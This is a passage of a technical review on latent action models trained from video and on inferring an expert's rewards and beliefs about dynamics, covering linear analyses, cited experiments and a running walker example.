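Action labels do not reliably correct this. The decoder has the same weakness as Torabi and colleagues' inverse model, so if it picks the most probable action for each code, the estimate stays at 0.7. Ki and colleagues' decoder outputs probabilities instead. It gives the correct 0.75 if the expert took the labelled steps, but so would cloning those steps directly.

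The overlap between actions is the hardest assumption to meet with expert data. Formally, the regions where the expert takes each action need only share a single point, because each region includes its boundary. An expert who drives to the right before the five-metre mark and to the left beyond it therefore satisfies the assumption at the mark. The predictions of a forward model that did not use the code would have to jump there. But a real network can change its prediction steeply within a centimetre of the mark and make errors on only 0.1% of the track.

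The networks also gain little accuracy from using the code when the expert is consistent, even where both actions occur. If the expert chooses left and right equally often, a forward model that ignores the code has an average squared error of at least 100 square centimetres. If the expert takes the less common action only 1% of the time, that minimum falls to 4, so using the code can reduce the error by only 1/25 as much. The experts in Schmidt and Jiang's games were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which usually keep some randomness. This may have made the codes easier to learn than from a skilled person's demonstrations.

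Pooling recordings of people with different habits would supply more overlap. Unlike in Schur's method, the observer would not need to know who made each recording, because the theorem assumes that transitions are deterministic.

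## How the forward model and the action code absorb the wrong changes

Lachapelle's theorem applies when the state and the expert's action fully determine the next frame and the expert's choices overlap. Ordinary video often breaks both conditions, because people walk through the background, cameras shake, and skilled demonstrators do much the same thing every time. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) points out that training a latent action model to predict the next frame then doesn't settle which changes belong in the code or how the forward model should use it. The forward model may therefore absorb the expert's policy by learning the expert's habits as part of the dynamics, and the code may absorb exogenous changes, such as a passer-by's movements.

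### A latent action model made of matrices

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* replaces the neural networks with matrices, which makes it possible to calculate what they learn. An observation o is a list of numbers, and the next observation is

o' = o + Xa + ε,

where the matrix X turns the action a into a change in the picture and ε is the exogenous change. The inverse dynamics model and the forward model are

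z = Co + Do' and ô' = Ao + Bz,

where ô' is the predicted next observation and the code z has far fewer numbers than o. Training chooses A, B, C and D to minimise the average squared length of the prediction error, which works out as

(A + BC + BD − I)o + (BD − I)(Xa + ε).

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged.

### When the forward model absorbs the policy

The paper writes the expert's action as a = Π_d o + π_s. The first term is the expert's habit, which anyone who knows the matrix Π_d can predict from the current observation. The second is a random part unrelated to o. After this substitution, the habit appears in the error only as a multiple of o. Since A can take any value, training can cancel everything that multiplies o by setting

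A = I − B(C + D) + (I − BD)XΠ_d.

(The last term appears transposed in the paper.) The remaining error is (BD − I)(Xπ_s + ε), which does not contain Π_d, so putting the habit in the code does not reduce the prediction error.

Suppose an operator keeps a trolley near the middle of its track. When it is a distance x from the middle, the operator moves it back by 0.95x, give or take a small random amount r. In one solution, the code contains the whole movement and the forward model adds it to x. In another, the forward model predicts that the trolley moves to 0.05x by itself, and the code contains only r. Both solutions predict every frame perfectly. Similarly, the corrections made by the driver who steers towards the middle of the lane could equally be a property of the car.

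In the second solution, the code omits the operator's correction, so a decoder would have to learn it from the labelled steps, which behavioural cloning could do without any video. The forward model is also a poor simulator for other agents, because it predicts that the trolley will return to the middle even if nobody moves it there.

The researchers checked the effect in a simulation with 128-dimensional observations and 8-dimensional actions. The simulated expert chose a = χΠ_d o + (1 − χ)π_s, so a larger χ made it more deterministic. The larger χ was, the less information about the action they could extract from the code. The variance of the random part, (1 − χ)π_s, shrinks quickly as χ grows, and at χ = 0.9 it is 1% of its value at χ = 0. Since the simulated world obeys the model's linear equations, this result confirms the algebra but doesn't show how large the effect is in real video.

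### When the code absorbs the world's changes

Now suppose the expert has no habits, so the current observation does not help predict the next change. The best A then cancels the o term, and the error is (BD − I)(Xa + ε). If the code has d numbers, BD can preserve at most d directions of change. The error is smallest when BD keeps the d directions in which Xa + ε varies most. This is principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data. The calculation uses only the sum of Xa and ε, so the code keeps the largest changes whether or not the expert's actions caused them.

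In the simulations, a second agent also caused changes in eight dimensions. When these were half the size of the changes caused by the actions, a code of eight numbers captured the actions and excluded the second agent's movements. When they were twice the size, the second agent's movements entered the code first. A longer code could then capture the actions too, but no code length excluded the second agent's movements. Noise half the size of the signal did almost no harm when it was spread evenly over all 128 dimensions, like that of a camera sensor. Such noise adds the same variance to every direction, so their order by variance stays the same.

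An expert's habits can turn weak noise into a serious problem. Suppose the trolley's position has a variance of 1, so that the operator's habitual corrections have a variance of about 0.9, and the random part has a variance of 0.1. A lamp in the picture also flickers, causing changes with a variance of 0.25, and the code has room for only one number. The table shows the average squared error of each solution.

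| The code describes | Forward model ignores the habit | Forward model learns the habit |
|---|---|---|
| The trolley's movement | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The lamp | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The trolley's movement varies four times as much as the lamp, so principal component analysis of the whole change would select the trolley. But error is lowest when the forward model predicts the operator's habit and the code describes the lamp.

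*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) measured how far the codes behind DreamDojo, the world model trained on first-person human video, depend on things other than actions. Two identical frames gave a code 0.53 times as large as that of an ordinary transition, so the model evidently has no consistent code for "nothing happened". Shifting a still frame by three pixels, as a small camera movement would, raised this only to about 0.55. Two different actions from the same recording also had more similar codes, on average, than the same action in two recordings (0.28 against 0.13, where 1 means that the codes point in the same direction). After the paper's corrections to the training, the relative size of the code fell to 0.04 for identical frames and to between 0.11 and 0.16 for shifted frames.

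### A proof that exogenous information leaks

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that the best linear code must contain exogenous information if the exogenous changes are varied enough. The forward model gets the current background from the current frame, but only the inverse dynamics model receives the next frame, so information about the background's next state can reach the prediction only through the code.

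We assume, for contradiction, that the best code contains no information about how the background changed. The matrix B maps the code to changes along certain directions in the space of observations, and without that information the prediction misses the background's changes along those directions. We can keep A and B but choose C and D so that the code supplies exactly what Ao leaves unexplained along those directions. The error there then falls to zero and stays the same elsewhere, so the original code was not the best.

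This argument holds only if the background varies in every direction of the observation space. In the simulation with a weak second agent, the exogenous changes occupied only eight of 128 dimensions, so the action code could leave them out. The proposition also doesn't quantify the information leak.

To look for leakage in a real system, Lee and colleagues tested LAPA using Bridge V2, a collection of robot recordings, and altered copies in which a simulated robot of a different type makes the same movements. In the swap test, the inverse dynamics model receives the original first frame and the altered second frame. The forward model then receives the original first frame and the resulting code. If the code contained only the movement, the prediction would show the original robot in its new position.

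Instead, the prediction resembled the altered frame. The researchers measured accuracy in decibels, where a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. Measured against the true next frame, the prediction made after the swap was 7.3 dB less accurate than an ordinary prediction, or about 5.4 times the squared error. Measured against the altered frame, it was only 1.9 dB less accurate than an ordinary prediction in the altered video. Ordinary predictions were only 1.4 dB worse for the altered robots than for the original robot, so the model's unfamiliarity with the altered robots does not explain the result.

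Garrido and colleagues, whose splicing test inspired the swap test, found that their codes carried only a little of the new scene. The two results are compatible, because the models differ and a code may have room for a robot arm's appearance but not for an entire unrelated scene. The swap test creates a transition that never occurs in real recordings, since robots do not change their bodies between frames. It therefore shows that LAPA's codes can carry the appearance of the next frame, but not how much of an ordinary code this takes up.

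### Action labels

Most latent action methods use labelled steps only at the end, to train the decoder. Using them earlier, while the code is being learned, can address both problems. In the linear model, this adds a penalty ‖a − Ez‖² for each labelled step, where the matrix E predicts the action from the code. The penalty favours changes that coincide with actions over changes that are just large. It also favours codes that contain the expert's habit, because the recorded action contains it too. In the trolley film, for example, a code that contains only r cannot predict the operator's full correction.

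In the linear simulation, labels for 1% of the samples were enough for the code to capture the actions despite exogenous changes that had previously overwhelmed it. The accompanying proof is weaker because it shows that the noise disappears completely from the code only as the weight on the labels grows without limit, and it assumes that actions and noise change the picture in different directions.

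Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested labels on four simulated robots, with 5,000 expert trajectories for each. The videos had moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. Under these conditions, LAPO did worse than plain behavioural cloning trained on the few labelled trajectories, so the unlabelled video did not help.

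They first improved LAPO without using more labels. Their version, LAOM, infers each code from frames up to ten steps apart, predicts a compressed description instead of every pixel, and enlarges the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. With data augmentation, these changes cut the squared error in predicting the true actions from the code by a factor of eight. But the robots' performance at most doubled, and was only slightly better than with plain cloning. This is expected from the linear model, because a longer code has room for the actions but also takes in more of the background. A policy trained to output such codes has to predict the background as well.

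Using action labels for about 2.5% of the data while LAOM learned its codes raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average. The robots then reached 44% of the performance of cloning with every action labelled. Labels also made compact codes practical, since shrinking the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them. The researchers tuned the latent action methods by checking how well the codes predicted the true actions across the whole data set. Engineers with mostly unlabelled video could not do this, so the results for these methods are closer to an upper bound.

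The benefit did not carry over well to a new body. When the codes came from video of three of the robots and the labels from the fourth, the labels still improved the codes, but the final policy performed no better than one cloned from scratch on the labelled steps. Projects that use human video to train robots may face the same problem, although the bodies in this test, such as a cheetah and a one-legged hopper, have very little in common.

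### Other sources of information

An engineer without action labels can supply other facts about the scene. Lee and colleagues compared some of these options by training LAPA's latent action model from scratch on Bridge V2. In the table, the movement error is the share of the variation in the robot's movement that a linear predictor could not recover from the code. The last column is the swapped prediction's accuracy against the altered frame minus its accuracy against the true frame, so a positive number indicates leakage.

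| Remedy | Movement error | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | +0.7 dB |
| Action labels | 0.12 | −4.0 dB |
| Paired recordings | 0.36 | −3.2 dB |
| Pretrained visual features | 0.32 | −3.4 dB |

All three remedies stopped the model from reproducing the altered frame, but only labels reduced the movement error by more than about a quarter. A code can evidently lose most of the unwanted information without gaining much information about the action.

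Paired recordings show the same movement under two conditions, such as two camera angles or two robot bodies. The model has to predict the next frame of one recording using the code from the other, so encoding a change helps only if it appears in both. The outside information is that both recordings show the same movement. Pairing does not make it easier for the code to capture the expert's habit. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the forward model still absorbs everything it can predict linearly from the current observation.

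**Pretrained visual features** come from a network such as DINOv2, trained on a large collection of other images. The latent action model then predicts the network's description of the next frame instead of the pixels. Lee and colleagues show that the average size of the exogenous changes equals how often the background changes multiplied by how strongly the description changes in response. Good features reduce the second factor. They reflect which parts of an image usually matter, but not which object is the agent, so a passer-by may stand out as clearly as the robot.

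**Data augmentation** alters the training images at random. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* analyses a scheme in which the inverse dynamics model receives both frames with the same random crop, while the forward model's input and target share a different one. The linear version adds random numbers instead of cropping. If the expert has no habits, the error is then smallest when A = I and C = −D, so the code depends only on the difference between the frames. This removes whatever stays the same between frames from the code, but not the exogenous changes.

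Augmentation can also discourage the forward model from absorbing the operator's habits. If a random shift changes the trolley's apparent position, the operator's correction still matches the real position, so a forward model that has learned the habit makes errors. In the lamp example, a code for the trolley's movement becomes the best choice when the variance of the random shifts exceeds 0.2. At a variance of 0.1, the lamp solution still has the lower error, at 0.18 against 0.25 for the movement solution. Augmentation relies on the engineer knowing that the shift doesn't change the effect of an action. This would be false for a crop that hid the end of the track, where the trolley can go no further.

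**Segmentation masks** mark the pixels that belong to the agent. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, use them in a method called MaskLAM, which keeps LAPO's networks but counts prediction errors only within the mask:

‖M ⊙ (ô' − o')‖² / |M|.

M is 1 for the agent's pixels and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and |M| is the number of agent pixels. A person provides the outside information about which object is the agent by drawing a box around it in the first frame. SAM 2.1, an existing segmentation model, then tracks the agent through the video.

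The researchers compared several methods on four simulated robots from the Distracting Control Suite, which Nikulin and colleagues also used, and on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The results below are for video with distractions, and a score of 1 equals the performance of the expert that made the recordings.

| Method | Control Suite: action error | Control Suite: performance | Meta-World: action error | Meta-World: performance |
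|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Optical flow | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Action labels | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Masks from SAM 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

On Meta-World, masks did slightly better than labels. On the Control Suite, masks produced codes almost as good as those from labels, but the resulting policies were clearly worse. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained with labels work better when a robot drifts away from the recorded states. The masks need not be exact, since codes from masks up to three pixels too large or too small still predicted the actions better than LAPO's codes did.

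Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, has given inconsistent results. It barely helped in this comparison, but Lee and colleagues found that it raised performance on one running robot from 0.05 to 0.18, about as much as labels or paired recordings did. Their test used changes of colour and viewpoint as distractions, but not the moving background videos.

A mask removes the lamp from the trolley film, but the forward model can still absorb the operator's habit, which remains in the pixels the mask keeps. Those pixels also include the agent, which shifts in the image when the camera shakes. *FreshVLA* (2026) deals with camera movement by selecting its training data. It trains its latent action model only on video from fixed cameras, stabilises the picture, and drops frames in which the background or lighting changes abruptly. This excludes the first-person video on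 which DreamDojo depends.

### Whether more varied recordings help

The linear model implies that the code would contain more information about the action if behaviour were less predictable. An engineer could get such behaviour by recording people exploring, making mistakes or carrying out different tasks from the same starting point. Lachapelle's requirement that the expert's actions overlap is another reason to record varied behaviour. Direct tests on codes learned from real video are scarce, but related experiments suggest that variety helps.

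*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compared training data for world models. In a maze of four rooms, data from random actions worked best, and data from near-expert agents required many more samples for the same accuracy. In a harder task, pushing a T-shaped block, broader data again made the model respond better to actions, but the best source depended on the behaviour used to test the model. Random exploration was less effective there because it seldom reached the important situations. Better data collection could help as much as tripling the number of samples. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) also identifies the lack of variety in expert demonstrations as a significant source of false predictions. Its world models received the real actions, so the result concerns the forward model rather than the action code.

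Alles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the action code in *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories*. They trained a latent action model on simulated robot data in which 5% of the trajectories had action labels, and compared it with a similar model that used only the labelled 5%. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, the unlabelled data raised the average score over three robots by 4 points when it came from an expert, 11 when it came from a mediocre agent, 21 when it was the accumulated experience of a learning agent, and about 30 when it came from an agent that explored.

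This pattern fits the linear model, but it could have other causes. One robot already scored 88 with the labelled expert data alone, which left little room for improvement, and some scores varied widely between runs. The models also received the robots' full state instead of video, and learned from recorded rewards as well as behaviour.

A policy that imitates varied recordings also copies the failures in them. To avoid this, Ki and colleagues learn the action codes from all the recordings, including failed attempts, but then train the policy to favour the recorded transitions that lead towards a chosen goal. Their method, LAPIS, is meant to improve on the recorded behaviour rather than only recover the expert's policy.

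With action labels for 5% of the trajectories, LAPIS succeeded in 62% of attempts to move a single cube, whereas cloning the codes succeeded in 4%. Cloning the real actions with every label succeeded in only 11%, so poor codes were not the main reason for the 4%. With 1% of the labels, LAPIS still reached 50%, and four competing methods reached at most 2%.

Ki and colleagues also show why a policy should not choose codes freely. They took codes that the robot could carry out in one state and searched for a way to achieve the same coded change in other states. In 73% of cases, they found no sufficiently close match. Mixtures of two feasible codes were often infeasible too. LAPIS therefore learns only from codes that occurred in the recordings. Ki and colleagues prove that, for a policy restricted in this way, an improvement measured on the codes carries over to the real robot if the dynamics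 are deterministic, each code identifies one outcome in a given state, and the decoder selects actions that produce that outcome.

They did not compare codes learned from expert recordings with codes learned from varied ones, so their results don't show whether variety stops the forward model from absorbing habits. Their decoder experiments give some evidence on whether an engineer could restore a missing habit afterwards. In principle, a decoder that receives the current state as well as the code could do this. Such a decoder raised success on the cube task from 54% to 74% with all the labels, but lowered it from 62% to 55% with 5% of them.

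## When actions are visible but the expert's beliefs about the dynamics are not

Action labels make the expert's policy identifiable. But anyone who wants to help the expert, or predict what the expert would do in a new situation, also needs to know the reasons behind the policy, including the expert's reward and internal model (the transition model the expert believes in). The expert plans with this model even where it is wrong. If an observer places no restrictions on the internal model, some choice of it can explain behavior that would otherwise look like the result of an odd goal or a mistake.

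### A cautious walker

Suppose a walker can take a safe path worth 5 or a short path worth 10. On the short path the walker may fall, and then receives −C instead of 10, where C is the cost of a fall. A walker who believes that the risk of falling is r expects 10(1 − r) − Cr from the short path, and prefers the safe one if

r(10 + C) > 5.

The walker takes the safe path. If the walker knows the true risk of 0.05, the penalty for a fall must be above 90. If the penalty is 20, the walker must believe the risk is above 1/6. We cannot tell from the choice alone which explanation is right, since any believed risk above zero fits if the penalty is high enough.

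Observing the walker repeatedly lets us replace the inequality with an equation. In a common model of imperfect choice, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its expected value. If the walker takes the safe path 90% of the time, that path's expected value must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, so r(10 + C) is about 7.2. This is still one equation with two unknowns, r and C. Every row of the table satisfies it, and the last column shows how the walker behaves after learning the true risk.

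| Believed risk | Cost of a fall | Safe path now | Safe path after learning the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 134 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 62 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.24 | 20 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 4.4 | 90% | 1% |

Random error alone is a poor explanation here, because at this level of randomness a walker with a penalty of 20 who knew the true risk would take the safe path only 3% of the time. Recording more falls does not help either, because falls reveal the true risk rather than the believed risk that the walker acts on.

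### Assuming that the expert knows the dynamics

Most methods for inferring rewards assume that the expert's internal model is correct, which selects the first row of the table. Economists call this assumption rational expectations and use it in dynamic discrete choice models. These are Markov decision processes in which a person chooses among a few options, such as working or retiring, and has tastes that vary randomly from one period to the next. Under this assumption, an analyst can estimate T(s'|s,a) from recorded outcomes and treat the result as the person's beliefs.

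Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determine how much remains unidentified even then. They credit John Rust (1994) with the general result that these models are not identified. In their own two-period model, the analyst must also fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random tastes, and the utility (economists' word for reward) of one reference option, now and in the future. Exactly one set of utilities for the other options then fits the data. If the analyst fixes these quantities differently, other utilities fit equally well.

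In the walker example, what a choice implies about the pain of a fall depends on the discount factor. Suppose the pain comes the next day and the walker knows the true risk. A single choice of the safe path then implies that the pain exceeds 100 if the walker gives tomorrow 0.9 times the weight of today, and 180 if the weight is 0.5. If the analyst fixes the discount factor and the distribution of tastes, but not the future utility of the reference option, the data still identify the difference in value between two plans. One plan starts with some option, takes the reference option next and then continues optimally. The other takes the reference option in both periods and then continues optimally. The data do not identify the utility of each option separately.

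Magnac and Thesmar themselves call the assumption about expectations "quite a strong assumption". People can learn the consequences of an option by watching others, but only if someone chooses it. Random tastes help because they lead somebody to try each option. But if every walker avoids the short path, no one finds out how risky it is, and an exaggerated fear of it can persist. Learning from an earlier generation also fails if the world has changed since.

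### Beliefs from choices that change over time

*Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) gives conditions under which choices reveal both preferences and beliefs. When a decision problem has a final period, beliefs about the future affect choices in every period except the last, which has no future to consider. If preferences and beliefs stay the same throughout, the way choices change as the end approaches therefore carries information about beliefs.

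Suppose 27% of workers in their final year take a training course, and 50% of otherwise identical workers take it a year earlier. The log-odds of training are −1 in the final year, when it can bring no future benefit, and 0 the year before, so the expected benefit must be worth 1. If a high wage in the final year is worth 4 more than a low one, and we ignore discounting, the workers believe that training raises their chance of a high wage by 25 percentage points. Recorded outcomes might show that the true increase is 40 points.

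If we didn't know the 4, we would be back with the walker's problem, because only the product of belief and value would be identifiable. An and colleagues use further periods to eliminate the unknown values from the equations. Their main theorem requires the following:

- The analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random tastes.
- Preferences and beliefs do not change over time, so nobody learns.
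- Choices change enough over time, and people believe that the options have sufficiently different effects.
- The analyst already knows what people believe about one option in one state.

The last condition is necessary because choices reveal only differences between beliefs. One possible anchor is a case where people are likely to be right. An and colleagues cite a survey in which people's estimates of their chances of survival matched official statistics at age 68 but differed substantially at other ages. With J states, the theorem requires 2J consecutive periods of data. If the analyst knows the beliefs about one option in every state, J + 1 periods are enough.

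When a problem has no final period, choices in a given state no longer change over time, so An and colleagues need a second state variable. People must understand how this variable changes, it must change independently of the first, and it must enter the utility function linearly. The analyst must also know their beliefs about one option in every state.

In simulations with three states, An and colleagues gave simulated people false beliefs and then estimated their utilities as if the beliefs were correct. The three estimates were off by 27%, 40% and 22%, and increasing the sample from 300 to 2,500 people did not reduce these errors. Estimating the beliefs as well removed the bias in the utilities, but the beliefs were harder to estimate. In one set of simulations with 2,500 people, an estimated probability had a standard error of 0.37, so most values between 0 and 1 remained plausible.

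The researchers applied the method to American survey data on whether married women aged 39 to 60 had paid work. The state was household income, in three bands, and the sample had 1,767 women before they excluded those with fewer than six years of data. According to the estimates, women in the middle band believed that their household had a 56% chance of staying in that band if they worked. The observed frequency was 92%. Women in the highest band, with household incomes above $150,000, apparently believed that they had a 45% chance of falling into the lowest band, below $17,000, if they did not work. This happened to fewer than 1%.

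An error of that size is hard to believe, and the unrestricted belief estimates may reflect something other than beliefs. The method assumes that preferences stay fixed from age 39 to 60, and attributes changes in choices over time to the approaching end of working life. If women come to enjoy work less as they age, or if their health declines, the resulting changes in their choices will affect the estimated beliefs.

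The estimates also suggest that beliefs had little influence on the decision to work. Correcting these beliefs would raise a low-income 55-year-old woman's probability of working from 45.9% to 47.5%, and would make high-income women about 6% less likely to work. When a large change in beliefs has such a small effect on choices, a small error in the measured choices can cause a large error in the inferred beliefs.

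### Tying beliefs to the recorded outcomes

Researchers in machine learning have also tried to estimate rewards and beliefs together. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, give separate parameters to the reward R, the internal model T̂ and the true transition model T. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of the recordings is

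Σ log π(a|s; R, T̂) + Σ log T(s'|s,a).

The internal model appears only in the first sum and the true model only in the second, so recorded outcomes provide no information about the expert's beliefs unless a further assumption connects the two models. Herman and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the models were identical.

Under this assumption, the agent's choices are evidence about the true dynamics. In their simulation, an agent crossed a landscape taken from a satellite image. Its moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, so a detour around the forest was often worthwhile. An observer who sees such detours has evidence that the forest is hard to cross, even without seeing anyone try. With few demonstrations, joint estimation recovered both the dynamics and the policy more accurately than two earlier methods did, and its results transferred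 better to a second landscape. But if the agent had been wrong about the forest, the observer would have made the same mistake.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser connection. They choose the reward and the internal model that maximise the average of

log π(a|s; R, T̂) + λ log T̂(s'|s,a)

over the recorded steps. The weight λ expresses how accurate the observer expects the expert's beliefs to be. When λ is zero, recorded outcomes have no influence on T̂. Increasing it pulls T̂ towards them.

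Without the second term, the fit can improve either by giving a higher reward to the places the expert visits or by making the expert more optimistic about reaching good places. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this confusion on a grid of 25 squares, where the expert walked to a goal in one corner and could not move diagonally. With λ = 0.001, the estimated reward was high even far from the goal, and the internal model included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. With λ = 0.5 or 10, the high rewards were close to the goal and the model included fewer impossible moves.

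In the walker's case, any positive λ gives the same result. Suppose the walker makes 1,000 trips, takes the short path on 100 of them and falls on 5. The second term is then 13.4λ lower for a believed risk of 0.24 than for one of 0.05. Since the cost of a fall can adjust to make the first term equally good for either belief, even a tiny λ selects a belief of 0.05 and a cost of 134. If the walker never takes the short path, there are no recorded outcomes for it, and the second term does not depend on its believed risk. The size of λ matters only when something else, such as a restriction on the reward, prevents the reward from adjusting to make every belief fit the actions equally well.

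In tests on simulated robots, Wei and colleagues' two algorithms outperformed earlier methods in six of nine settings. The researchers set λ high, so training made the model pessimistic about actions the expert had not taken wherever data were scarce. This kept the learned policy close to behavior covered by the data, which is useful for control. But the pessimism comes from the training objective, so it does not show what the expert thought of those actions. The experiments did not include experts with known misconceptions, and Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

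### Tasks with known goals

If the observer knows what the expert wants, the remaining unknown is what the expert believes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, therefore ask people to perform tasks with known rewards, and look for the internal model that best explains their actions. They assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s,a), where

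Q(s,a) = Σ T̂(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')] and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

The sum in the first equation runs over next states, and the sum in the second runs over actions. Q is the value the person expects from an action under their internal model T̂. The algorithm adjusts T̂ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

A single task is usually not enough to identify the expert's beliefs about the dynamics. If a person always heads for the same target, an internal model in which every action leads straight to that target can explain whatever the person does. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain the person's behaviour toward all of them.

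We can apply this to the walker by changing the value of the paths. Suppose the walker is indifferent between them when the short path is worth 15 and the safe one 5, and again when they are worth 20 and 9. An extra 5 on the short path then offsets an extra 4 on the safe one, so the walker expects to collect the extra 5 only 80% of the time and believes the risk of falling is 0.2. From 15 × 0.8 − 0.2C = 5, the cost of a fall is 35. The observer needed to know how much each change was worth and that it did not affect the walker's beliefs, but did not need to know the cost of a fall in advance.

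Reddy and colleagues also use a second constraint, which assumes that people know what effects are possible but may be wrong about which action produces them. For example, someone may expect "left" to do what "down" actually does. This assumption reduces the number of possible internal models. It helped when a simulated user confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but helped less consistently when the confusion varied from place to place. In another simulation, the user steered an object as if it had no inertia, and the algorithm correctly recovered this belief from 49 tasks.

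The researchers then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible flag positions was a separate task, and each player gave five demonstrations per task. The best-fitting internal model was a slower version of the game. They used it to build an assistant that worked out where each command would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, then chose the action in the real game that came closest to that result.

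Each player completed 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it, in an order that varied between players. With the assistant, they landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), both with p < 0.0001. The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%, and players took 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

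These results show that the inferred model was useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players believed it. A player who knows the true speed but reacts late might press the same buttons as one who expects a slower game. The researchers compared the assistant only with no assistance, so they cannot separate the benefit of inferring beliefs from that of slowing the spacecraft down. The model fitted to each player's own data also matched the one fitted to earlier players, as we would expect if players shared a misconception, but also if they shared a limit on reaction speed. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler model because the real one is too complicated.

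Their internal models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and they say that larger ones would need stronger constraints. In principle the algorithm can also work when the rewards are unknown, but they found that the right beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

### Using choices to learn the true dynamics

Known goals can serve a different purpose if the observer trusts the expert's judgement. Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, assume that the reward is known and that the expert acts almost optimally under the true dynamics. They then use the expert's choices to fill gaps in the recorded outcomes. Their method, inverse transition learning, looks for the transition model closest to the observed frequencies that satisfies two constraints in every state the expert visited:

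- Every action the expert took is better than every action the expert avoided by at least ε.
- The actions the expert took differ in value by at most ε.

The observer chooses ε, which sets how far from optimal the expert may be. A Bayesian version of the method measures the remaining uncertainty by producing many transition models that satisfy the constraints.

This method assumes the expert's beliefs are correct rather than estimating them, so a walker's exaggerated fear of falling would inflate the estimated risk of the path. If the walker always takes the safe path, a fall carries a penalty of 20 and ε is 1, the constraints require a fall risk of at least 0.2, four times the true risk.

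The experiments suggest that the constraints improve decisions much more than they improve the estimate of the dynamics. In a grid world, a plan based on simple counts of the recorded outcomes chose a near-optimal action in 37% of states. Inverse transition learning raised this to 65%, and the Bayesian version to 78%. The transition model from the non-Bayesian version was only about 3% closer to the true one than the simple counts were. Many transition models lead to the same good choices, so knowing the choices does little to narrow down the model.

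Benac and colleagues also used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Their models recommended an action that the researchers classed as near-optimal in every state, while three other methods did so in 51% to 56% of states. Much of this success follows from the constraints, which force the model to rank the clinicians' treatments above the alternatives in every state the clinicians encountered. If clinicians avoid a good treatment because they overestimate its dangers, the model will learn that the treatment is bad. The method's reliability therefore depends on clinicians being generally sensible, though imperfect, which the researchers consider a reasonable assumption.

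### Two ways to misread a person

An observer who wrongly assumes that the expert's beliefs are correct mistakes the expert's errors for preferences. Suppose the walker believes the risk of falling is 0.24 and has a fall cost of 20, but a robot assistant infers a cost of 134. If the robot applies this cost elsewhere, it will refuse a gain of 1 that carries a 1% risk of falling, although the walker, knowing that risk, would accept. Even small errors in the expert's beliefs matter, because Skalse and Abate's result about small errors in the transition model also applies to them.

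Mistaking a real preference for a false belief can be more dangerous than the reverse. If the walker has fragile bones and a fall really carries a penalty of 134, an assistant that attributes the walker's caution to a false belief will recommend the short path. It will also discount the walker's objections, because it attributes them to the same misunderstanding. A method that leaves beliefs free can explain away almost any preference this way unless known goals, an anchor or some other constraint prevents it.

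Differences between people make the constraints harder to satisfy. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study single choices by people who are unsure how good each option is and must spend effort to find out. In their model, the probability of choosing an option depends on its actual payoff and on how likely the person was to choose it before learning anything. That initial likelihood reflects the person's prior beliefs. An option that looks bad enough in advance is never chosen, even if its actual payoff is high.

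Kristensen and Zhu prove that, with enough observed variation, an analyst can recover these prior beliefs from people's choices if people differ only in ways the analyst can see. If they also differ in unseen ways, the analyst must assume that their beliefs are not too far from the truth. For example, some walkers may have weak knees that aren't recorded in the data. A fall would hurt them more, and an analyst could mistake their extra caution for a belief that falling is more likely.

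Asking people what they expect avoids some of these problems. Economists have used surveys of expectations to study retirement, schooling and smoking, but An and colleagues note that such data are scarce, and nobody can collect them for historical records. Telling people the true risk can also help. If the walker accepts that it is 0.05 and still takes the safe path nine times out of ten, a false belief about the risk was not the reason.
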